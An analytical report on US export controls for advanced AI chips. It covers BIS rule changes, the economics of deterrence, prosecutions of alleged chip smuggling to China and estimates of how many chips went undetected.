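A broader rule usually has more exceptions and definitions, and people misunderstand it more often. In Louis Kaplow's 1995 model, a complex rule can separate harmful acts from harmless ones more precisely, but people have to spend time or money to learn what it requires, and some won't.

Some violations of environmental rules seem to result from ignorance. Cohen describes a 1996 study by Brehm and Hamilton of factories that failed to report their toxic emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency under a new rule. Brehm and Hamilton assumed that a factory with other environmental permits was more likely to know about the rule, and that one with previous violations was more likely to be evading it. They found considerable support for ignorance as an explanation and some evidence of deliberate evasion.

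The chip rules have also caused confusion. In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sold to companies with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer was in a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into another part of the regulations in January 2025, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters then asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS said that it did in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May. A company could have misread the law in good faith during the year between the announcement and the guidance.

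Mistakes weaken deterrence by reducing the reward for trying to comply. If smugglers face a 25 percent chance of a $10 million fine and careful firms face a 5 percent chance of the same fine for an error, complying saves $2 million on average, rather than the $2.5 million it would save if careful firms were never fined. Mistakes also take up investigators' time. Suppose a rule covering 1,000 shipments produces 20 diversions and 50 honest errors, so about two in seven violations are diversions. If BIS extends the rule to 4,000 shipments and finds 25 diversions and 200 errors, the share falls to one in nine. Unless agents can tell diversions from errors by reading the file, most of their cases will be honest errors.

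### What smugglers do with a narrow rule

One reason for a broad rule is that smugglers can switch to routes a narrow rule doesn't cover. Suppose that BIS polices one transit country heavily, and that sending the servers through another country, which the rule doesn't cover, would add $500,000 to the cost. However many inspectors BIS sends to the first country, they can't cost a smuggler more than $500,000, because he can switch to the second. The extra cost of the cheapest uncovered route therefore limits deterrence, and the only ways to raise that limit are to cover the route or make it more expensive.

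Goods can be substitutes too. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, BIS underestimated in its 2022 rule how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips, which is inefficient but works. It also relied too much on a limit on the speed of connections between chips, and manufacturers could easily offer products that stayed within that limit. None of this required smuggling. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model, a modest standard gets more firms to comply, but their compliance is worth little if they can still supply what the rule was meant to withhold.

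A third substitute was to rent computing power instead of buying it. In January 2009, BIS concluded that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not lawfully ship to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers.

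A broader rule can also make violations easier to recognise. Suppose that 1,000 server shipments a year go to a transit country and that 50 of them will end up with forbidden buyers. If no shipment needs a licence, all 1,000 look alike to a customs officer, and 40 random inspections will find two diversions on average. If every shipment needs a licence, suppose that exporters get one for 940 of the 950 legitimate shipments and forget for the other 10, while smugglers get 20 licences by lying and send 30 shipments without one. An officer who inspects the 40 unlicensed shipments will then find 30 diversions.

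In this example, inspectors catch fifteen times as many smugglers under the licence requirement with the same number of inspections, even though the rule covers a thousand more transactions. Smugglers who lie on their applications also name a final user, whom an officer can visit before the servers leave, and prosecutors can use their false statements against them. Under a narrow rule the first sale is lawful, so investigators must find out what happened afterwards and show what the seller knew.

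The broader rule, however, moves part of the work from agents to licensing officers, who must process at least 960 applications. If they are slow, honest buyers wait, and if they are careless, more smugglers get licences. The method also fails when a shipment's papers describe the servers as something else, because the officer doesn't know that the shipment needs a licence. Even so, the broader rule doesn't necessarily dilute enforcement in this example. It reduces the number of checks per covered shipment, but each check may be far more productive.

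### Two broad rules that BIS set aside

The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest attempt. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by group of countries. It would also have required licences for the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American allies protested before BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS then took a year and a half to rescind it formally.

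Because BIS never enforced the rule, it provides no evidence on whether worldwide licensing would have overwhelmed the agency or exposed smugglers. While the rule stayed on the books, the probability of detection was zero, and so was the expected penalty. The rule therefore deterred no one who knew of BIS's decision not to enforce it, but cautious exporters still had to work out which of its provisions mattered.

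The affiliates rule widened the set of restricted buyers. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Until September 2025, the restrictions did not apply to a separate company owned by a listed organisation unless BIS listed that company too. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended the restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations. The US Treasury has long used the same test for financial sanctions.

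BIS argued that enforcement was difficult because listed organisations could create new companies faster than officials could list them, and each addition required a new rule. Automatic coverage attaches the restriction to the owner, which is much harder to replace than a subsidiary. Harrington's watch-list scheme would need the same change to work in the chip trade, but a shell company whose formal owner has no recorded link to a listed organisation would still fall outside the rule.

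The costs fell on exporters, who would have to find out who owned each foreign customer. BIS could hold them strictly liable if they got it wrong. The government's public screening list would no longer include every restricted company, so checking a name against it would not be enough. If a seller knew that a listed organisation owned part of a customer but not how much, it would have to find out, apply for a licence or find an exception. BIS acknowledged that this could take more time and resources, but expected sellers to manage because they should already be making the same checks for the Treasury.

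A 50 percent ownership threshold also leaves out companies just below it. BIS reserved the power to list such companies individually, told sellers to treat a significant minority stake as a red flag, and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. A lower threshold would cover more of these companies but require sellers to trace many more small shareholdings.

BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to trade relations with China. An exporter deciding whether to pay for ownership checks has to guess whether the rule will return, which depends more on diplomacy than on anything in the models.

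### A lawful channel for H200-class chips

In January 2026, BIS instead loosened its policy for one group of chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had presumed it would refuse a licence to export any controlled high-end chip to China. It now considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, the more capable successor to the H100. These chips must have a total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing speed, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

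The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders, and that its total shipments of the model to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before each shipment. At the same time, the White House announced a 25 percent tariff on chips of this class, which applies mainly to those destined for other countries.

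A lawful channel can reduce the profit from smuggling. Under the present maximum fine, the break-even detection rate is half the markup on the American price. If Chinese buyers could get as many H200s as they wanted for 25 percent more than the American price, smugglers couldn't charge more than that, and a detection rate of 12.5 percent would deter a solvent firm, compared with 41 percent for B300 servers at April 2026 prices. Enforcement agents could then concentrate on the newer chips that remain off limits. Allowing the H200 sales is close to Mookherjee and Png's recommendation to keep a range of less harmful acts legal.

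The cap on the black-market price holds only if lawful chips are plentiful, and the conditions make that doubtful. A buyer who can't get a licence, or who won't identify remote users, will still pay more for smuggled chips. Lawful trade also makes smuggled chips somewhat harder to detect. When nobody could lawfully send H200s to China, finding one in a Chinese data centre showed that someone had broken the rule. If half of the H200s there came in under licence, an investigator has to trace the individual chip to establish whether it was smuggled.

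The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the policy creates ambiguity and is hard to enforce, and that it gives China more high-end chips to develop better models. The second objection would hold even if BIS enforced every condition perfectly. A looser rule that everyone obeys is better than a strict one that many ignore only if the chips it allows do much less harm than the chips it blocks. That isn't obvious here, because the H200 is more powerful than the H100, on which many developers trained their models.

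BIS kept the exception narrow in other respects. Shipments to China from third countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. The only lawful route is therefore directly from the United States to a buyer in China, which makes an H200 that reaches China any other way easier to recognise as a violation.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of the rental gap. A seller now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if the seller knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is roughly the computing capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also applies if a data centre starts such a service after receiving the chips.

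Officials add up capacity across data centres that operate as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the service among linked sites. Small customers below the threshold remain outside the rule, which spares BIS many minor licence applications. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier services contestable.

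The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because BIS reasons that they don't pose the same threat. Kaplow's complex rules make this kind of distinction possible. But to apply the exemption, an operator has to know what its customers are running, and it may be wrong. A simpler rule would have covered these systems too, but it would have blocked business that BIS regards as mostly harmless.

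The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes as posing a higher than normal risk of diversion. This is close to Lando and Shavell's advice, because BIS has announced where it will look harder and has not tried to require licences worldwide. The requirement also makes unlicensed shipments to these countries recognisable, as in the customs example.

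Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the new country licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The exemption removes many low-risk applications, so licensing officers can concentrate on the rest. But it also treats American ownership as a sign of honesty, and prosecutors in the Florida case allege that the front company was a realty firm in Tampa. The reporting requirement therefore matters, because BIS can compare the reports with what its officers later find on site.

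Smugglers can still move to a sixth country. But the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, in consultation with other officials, and BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It threatens those governments with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under the export rules, and the foreign companies involved with a place on the Entity List. These are collateral sanctions, and a host country has far more to lose from them than a shell company does.

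The threat deters only if governments believe it. Carrying it out would hurt American chip sellers and relations with countries whose help BIS needs to inspect warehouses. The suspension of the affiliates rule suggests that Washington will set a control aside when trade talks require it. But the threat doesn't have to be certain. If losing access to new chips would cost a country $5 billion, a one-in-fifty chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100 million, enough to pay for many customs inspectors.

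Closing the rental gap may also make smuggling more profitable. While Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips abroad, they had less reason to pay a high price for smuggled ones. Asking prices of about $3 million for a B300 server in December 2026 fit this explanation, but they appeared within weeks of the new rule and could also reflect a shortage of servers. If the rule pushes prices up, BIS will need a higher detection rate for physical smuggling than it needed before.

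### Thresholds for training runs

Laws on large training runs involve a similar choice about where to set the threshold. A lower threshold covers more runs, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that it also increases the number of actors who could break the rule, and so the cost of enforcing it. They expect the search for undeclared computing capacity to fail first, because small facilities look much like ordinary buildings. A higher threshold makes it easier for a developer to avoid reporting by splitting a large run into parts or spreading it over several sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers this feasible, though less efficient than training in one place, and recommends that governments also require the registration of computing clusters above limits on speed or memory, along with chip tracking and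 support for whistleblowers. Registration would make hidden capacity a violation in itself, much as a licence requirement does for an undeclared shipment, but it would also cover many honest operators, whose filings somebody would have to check.

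## Case records: who has been caught and what they paid

Every calculation so far has assumed a detection probability and a penalty. Court files and settlements show what happens to companies and people after they are caught, but not how likely they were to be caught. The main cases concern chips, servers and chipmaking tools. The table shows where they stood in early December 2026.

| Case | What moved, and when | Defendants | Admitted or alleged | Paid or recovered |
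|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 Nvidia A100 chips, October 2024 to January 2025; agents stopped 10 supercomputers and 50 H200 chips | Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li and two others, all in the US | Alleged, as of May 2026 | Government seeks the 50 H200 chips |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, shipped or attempted, October 2024 to May 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global and two other men, all in the US | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; alleged against the other two | Over $50 million in chips and cash |
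| Supermicro and Megaspeed, New York | About $2.5 billion of servers, from about October 2023 | Ting-Wei Sun and Yih-Shyan Liaw, in the US; Ruei-Tsang Chang and Shuwei Shao, fugitives | Sun pleaded guilty; alleged against the rest | Two frozen bank accounts |
| Lui, California | $300 million of servers | Greg Lui, California | Charged; reports conflict on whether there is a conviction | None reported |
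| Cadence | Chip-design tools for a Chinese university, 2015 to 2021 | The company | Admitted in a guilty plea | $95 million to BIS; over $140 million with criminal penalties |
| Applied Materials | $126 million of chipmaking machines, after September 2020 | The company and its Korean subsidiary | Civil settlement | $252 million |

### What the defendants have admitted

Only part of this record is undisputed. Cadence admitted in its plea agreement that employees had transferred sensitive design technology to a Chinese university, Gerut reports. The US government believes the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for nuclear and other military simulations. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025, two months before prosecutors made Operation Gatekeeper public.

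One of the four defendants in the Supermicro case has pleaded guilty. On 8 October 2026, Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer", admitted four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea shows that he took part in a conspiracy, but it doesn't prove what Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, knew or did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in spring 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

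On 8 December prosecutors unsealed an indictment that replaces the earlier one. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shao, a Chinese citizen. Prosecutors allege that Shao ordered servers through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). No court has yet heard any of this evidence.

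The Lui case is the least settled of the six. Constantin reported on 10 October that prosecutors had charged a California man the week before with sending $300 million worth of servers to China. Some reports describe the case as a conviction, but a trial within days of a charge would be extraordinary, so the $300 million is best treated as an allegation.

In one smaller case, prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English began working together in May 2023 and used false paperwork to make it appear that the final users were in Thailand. A company's compliance controls stopped their order for 750 servers. In another smaller case, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 B300 servers entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

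A charge can also fail. EconoTimes reviewed five American prosecutions with 14 defendants, which had produced guilty pleas and judgments but also a ruling that excluded key evidence. Such rulings lower the detection probability even when investigators have found the right people.

### How the cases came to light

The alleged Supermicro scheme ran for more than two years before anyone was charged, and at least one count of the servers failed to uncover it. EconoTimes reports that Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working dummy units because the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that one auditor was away at the time, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

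The US Commerce Department did its own inspection in December 2025. According to the indictment, Sun and others were recorded the day before moving serial-number labels onto dummy servers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. Charges followed three months later.

These allegations closely fit the theory of announced inspections. The group evidently knew when the officer was coming and used the time to prepare. Dummy servers were cheap compared with the $2.5 billion of servers at stake. If the allegations are true, a clean inspection is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose BIS visits the sites of 20 percent of diverted shipments, and staging deceives the officer three times in four. The visits then expose only 5 percent of diversions, but BIS's annual total of completed checks is the same as if no officer had been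 deceived.

The main evidence in the Zheng case is messages between the defendants, which prosecutors have put before a court. Gerut reports that in March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch that mentioned customers in China, and that Zheng told him to delete those lines because they would attract the government's attention. Zheng added that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

The same case shows that a refusal has little consequence for a would-be smuggler. After the $170 million order failed, the group allegedly tried to buy another 500 servers. That deal also failed, but the defendants remained free until March 2026, nearly three years after the alleged scheme began.

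In the Florida case, agents stopped two of the alleged shipments, but the 400 A100 chips, an older model than the H100, had already been sent. Losing the two stopped shipments may have cost the buyers more than any fine on Janford could. In fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 232 seizures and 705 detentions of shipments across all the goods it controls, along with 455 warning letters.

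The Applied Materials case required no detective work of this kind, because the seller and the buyer were both large companies with known addresses. BIS wrote to Applied Materials in September 2020 that it needed a licence to sell certain goods to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and put SMIC on the Entity List three months later. The dispute was about what the law covered.

### Established companies pay the large fines

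Applied Materials is the clearest case of a violator paying the statutory maximum of twice the transaction value. The company feared that waiting for licences would put $1 billion a year of business at risk, according to the compliance-data firm Kharon (2026). It therefore began building its ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon wafers, partly in the United States and finishing them in South Korea. It reasoned that American export law no longer applied to a machine "substantially transformed" abroad. That test exists in tariff law, but the export rules don't contain it.

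If Applied earned 40 percent on the $126 million of sales, its gain was about $50 million, and a fine of $252 million would deter it at any detection rate above 20 percent. But the company was also protecting a customer. A 40 percent margin on $1 billion of annual sales is $400 million a year. If waiting for licences had cost Applied a full year of that business, breaking the rule would have been profitable even if the maximum fine were certain. Applied might have lost far less, but the law bases the fine on the shipments that BIS can prove, not on the business they preserved.

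Delay reduces the penalty further. BIS announced the settlement in February 2026, up to five years after the earliest shipments. For a company that discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, a $252 million fine paid after five years costs about as much as $156 million paid at once. The multiple on those shipments falls from 2 to about 1.2. BIS could offset this by adding interest, but where the fine is already at the legal maximum, that would require a change in the law.

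BIS seems to have asked for the maximum partly because the company was wealthy. Fisher-Owens, an export controls specialist whom Kharon interviewed, pointed out that BIS mentioned Applied's multi-billion-dollar revenue in the settlement documents, and thought BIS believed big companies ignore small penalties. The basic model gives no reason to fine a rich firm more for the same harm and the same p, but it explains why large fines fall on rich firms, because only they can pay them.

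In the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over chip technology sent to China, by Gerut's count. Applied Materials' $252 million and Cadence's $95 million to BIS make up 83 percent of that. Both are American companies that need export privileges to stay in business, and neither used a fake buyer to get AI servers into China.

Some of the companies that paid smaller penalties seem to have misunderstood the law. Kharon lists settlements of about $1.5 million each in early 2026 with Exyte, a German company; Solventum, a Minnesota health-care company; and Coastal PVA, a California maker of brushes used in chipmaking. Coastal had no formal export compliance policies, and a senior executive told BIS that the company hadn't known its sales to SMIC needed a licence. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary did not realise that the American rules also covered sales within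 China. A fine may teach companies like these to check the rules, but it is weak evidence of whether the law deters people who already know it.

### Prison, front companies and defendants abroad

People who can't pay face prison instead. BIS's cases produced 2,668 months of imprisonment in fiscal 2025, an average of 41 months across the 65 convictions. The maximum for one violation of the export statute is 20 years. The average for people is somewhat higher because some of the convicted were companies, but the total also includes 192 months for a defendant whose crimes included a cocaine conspiracy. A man who conspired to send aircraft parts to a sanctioned party in Venezuela got 30 months.

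For chip smugglers, these prison sentences are a better guide than the maximum. A helper who expected 41 months and would pay $3 million to avoid them would face an expected cost of $750,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent. The theory section's example of a helper who would pay $8 million to avoid prison fits someone who expects a much longer sentence.

Whether a defendant can be tried depends mainly on where they are. In the Supermicro case, Liaw, an American citizen, is awaiting trial. Sun, a Taiwanese broker, is in home detention in New York, and a judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Shao and Chang, a former sales manager who lives in Taiwan, are fugitives whom American courts can't reach. Prosecutors say one of them paid for servers and arranged their shipment to China.

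Sun's agreement with prosecutors requires him to give them information and testimony if they ask for it. They charged Shao two months after Sun's plea, but the Justice Department says it had been investigating for over a year, so the timing doesn't prove that Sun's information led to the charge. Even if it did, prosecutors can get little more than a warrant when the person a helper names is in China. The warrant will make it harder for Shao to travel and to buy openly from American companies, but it won't put him on trial.

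Taiwan's case suggests that transit countries could partly remedy this by prosecuting diversion under their own laws, because an organiser who is safe from extradition could still be prosecuted at home. The Keelung indictment names more people than any of the American chip cases in the table. But governments in the region have little reason to bring such cases if most of the harm falls on the United States.

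The front companies seem to matter little once a case begins. Prosecutors said Janford Realtor had never completed a real-estate deal, so it presumably had no business to lose. BIS describes "cut-out companies in Southeast Asia" in the Supermicro scheme, but the defendants are individuals. Hao Global, however, pleaded guilty alongside its owner. In fiscal 2025, BIS issued 29 orders denying export privileges to parties after their convictions, but it can't issue one against an organiser whom no court has tried. BIS would have to use its other powers against someone like Shao, such as a temporary denial order or a place on the Entity List.

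Authorities have recovered little of the money so far. The Supermicro, Lui and Gatekeeper cases together involve about $3 billion of goods, if the allegations are true. Prosecutors reported seizing just over $50 million in Gatekeeper, about 2 percent of that total. Reports of the Supermicro case mention only two frozen accounts at a Taiwanese bank. The recovered share may rise, because courts usually order forfeiture after a conviction and most of the defendants have yet to face trial. But the defendants have had years to move whatever they earned before 2025.

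### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case connects these cases to Nvidia, which designs the chips. According to the Justice and Commerce departments, Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after it identified possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police inspected a site. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives this timeline.

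The affair became a public scandal in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025 and whom some American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He resigned in November after two weeks of reports about this and other affairs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). The finance chief, Colette Kress, briefly replaced him.

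Huang's departure lasted less than two weeks. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him, days after saying it did not intend to (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The board said information from senior government officials had made it confident that he posed no national security risk. President Trump, who had pressed for Huang's return, said the attorney general knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Trump also called for Nvidia to continue its internal review of export control compliance (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

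No official has accused Nvidia of a crime. The December indictment appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, and it does not accuse Nvidia or Huang of direct involvement (Oreskovic 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia's own investigation continues, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission is examining whether the company's disclosures misled investors.

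The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked the Commerce Secretary to provide records by 1 December. They wanted to know whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the "customer's customer's customer". This fits the earlier argument that a chip designer seldom sees the final buyer. But Nvidia could cut off a company, and Huang said it had blacklisted Megaspeed because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. The blacklisting came a month after Commerce had asked for records, so the published timeline doesn't show whether Nvidia would have acted without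 the government's prompting.

Another weakness of a blacklist is that it stops only buyers who order under their own names. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that Shao's companies placed orders that hid Megaspeed's involvement. If so, a seller who checked only the name on the order would have missed it. After the scandal, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board. That may improve its checks, but an officer who reports partly to the chief executive is badly placed to question the chief executive's dealings.

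Nvidia's shares rose about 34 percent by midday on the news of Huang's return. For a company already worth trillions of dollars, a change of that size far exceeds any fine in the export statute, so investors can punish a listed company much more heavily than BIS can. But they were reacting to the loss and recovery of a chief executive, so the episode doesn't show that they would punish a proven smuggling violation as severely.

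### The cases that never reach a court

If every allegation in the Supermicro, Lui and Gatekeeper cases is true, the authorities have discovered about $3 billion of diverted goods. The total value of diverted goods is unknown, so we can't tell from these files what share the authorities discover. The $3 billion could be half of a $6 billion trade or a tenth of a $30 billion trade.

The Supermicro case also accounts for most of the $3 billion total, which would be about $460 million without it. If that investigation had failed, any detection rate based on the total would be less than a sixth as high, even though smugglers would have moved just as many servers.

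The cases that come to light are probably not typical. They tend to involve people living in the United States, sellers with compliance departments and defendants who wrote their plans down. A diversion that begins with a lawful sale abroad, between people who never visit America and discuss it only in person, leaves much less for an American investigator to find. Estimates based on court papers of the usual size, route or profit of a smuggling deal will therefore be skewed towards the deals that are easiest to prosecute.

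Trends are just as hard to interpret. BIS counted 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and its criminal and civil penalties rose from about $16 million to $324 million. The increase could come from agents working harder, from more smuggling, or from a few large cases that happened to end in the same year. Cases can also take years to resolve. Cadence's illegal exports stopped in 2021, but the company didn't settle until 2025. If smuggling fell sharply in 2026, the drop might not show up in court records until about 2030.

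The case files also can't show how many people the law has deterred. Zheng and Kelly allegedly knew about the embargo and went ahead, which would mean the threat was too weak to deter them. Others may have considered the same profits and decided against the risk, but prosecutors would have had nothing to charge them with.

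## Estimates of undetected smuggling, and black-market prices

Three groups of researchers have tried to estimate total smuggling, including undetected shipments. The highest central estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. It excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

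### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Epoch estimated the flow of smuggled chips both where they leave lawful trade and where they reach buyers in China, then combined the results.

To estimate diversion, Epoch added up the allegations for 2024 and 2025 that it found in indictments and press investigations. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up 89 percent of the H100-equivalents, with 141,000 from the Supermicro case and 111,000 from Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference between the at least 136,000 Nvidia processors the company had imported and the equivalent of about 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have since alleged that a defendant in the Supermicro case ordered servers for Megaspeed, so Epoch may have counted some chips twice.

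Epoch then adjusted the list down for weak allegations and up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers reached China, as did between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It subtracted roughly another fifth to account for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divided by the share of smuggling that has come to light, with a median assumption of about 25 percent.

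A rough calculation using the midpoint for the two big cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Taking off a fifth leaves 153,000, and dividing by 24.5 percent, the assumed share that came to light, gives about 625,000. Epoch instead drew random values for every uncertain input many times and got a median of 530,000, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. In the rough calculation, changing only the share that came to light moves the total from 190,000 (at 80 percent) to 1.5 million (at 10 percent), a range nearly as wide as Epoch's interval.

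Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and nearly 100 shops a month later. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper bound for the months in 2025 when the United States had barred the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, because one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware in that period. It also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, and scaled up the total to include the rest.

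The result was 700,000, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is so wide because Epoch's assumptions for 2024 allow for anything from 60 dealers selling 500 chips each a year, or 30,000 in total, to 150 dealers selling 5,000 each, or 750,000 in total.

Epoch's combined estimate of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch gave the diversion estimate more weight, because averaging skewed distributions can raise the median. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million, with a median of 500,000. If the two are independent, the median of their average is 650,000. Averaging also narrows the interval, but this is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Both rely on some of the same press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

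### A borrowed detection rate

Epoch's main text gives the share of smuggling that came to light as 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives it as 10 to 60 percent. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, which in the rough version is 190,000 H100-equivalents at 80 percent and 255,000 at 60 percent.

Another note explains that detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud influenced Epoch's choice of 25 percent. Epoch thought fraud was a closer analogy than drug smuggling. Nobody has measured the share of chip smuggling that is detected.

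The detected share of smuggling could be lower or higher than the analogy suggests. A tax authority has a list of taxpayers and a return from most of them, and a large company has auditors and employees who may talk. A front company that places one order from a transit country leaves much less evidence, which suggests a lower share. But Epoch points out that catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals, which suggests a higher one. The Supermicro investigation, for example, exposed about two years of alleged orders at once.

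The resale estimate doesn't use the 25 percent, so it offers a partial check. Dividing the 153,000 H100-equivalents of discounted allegations by the resale median of 700,000 gives 22 percent, which is close to 25, but dividing by the two ends of the resale interval gives 7 percent and 67 percent. Epoch compares rates of 10 and 80 percent and says that the evidence "does not allow us to choose between them with confidence." Dividing Epoch's 282,000 by its 660,000 to get a detection rate of 43 percent would be circular, because the 660,000 depends partly on an assumed rate.

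### The other estimates

Grunewald and Fist had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China in 2024. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk and sending on part of what they buy. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, added an estimate for 2025. The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

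| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The two readings of the 2024 figure differ because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as an H100, while Epoch accounted for the many older and slower A100s among them.

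The ranges overlap considerably, but this is weak confirmation because the estimates share a source. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's total for 2024, and Epoch took its dealer numbers and sales volumes for that year from the same paper. A single prosecution can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro charges.

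Grunewald and Fist also tried a more direct count. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several middlemen may also have advertised the same servers.

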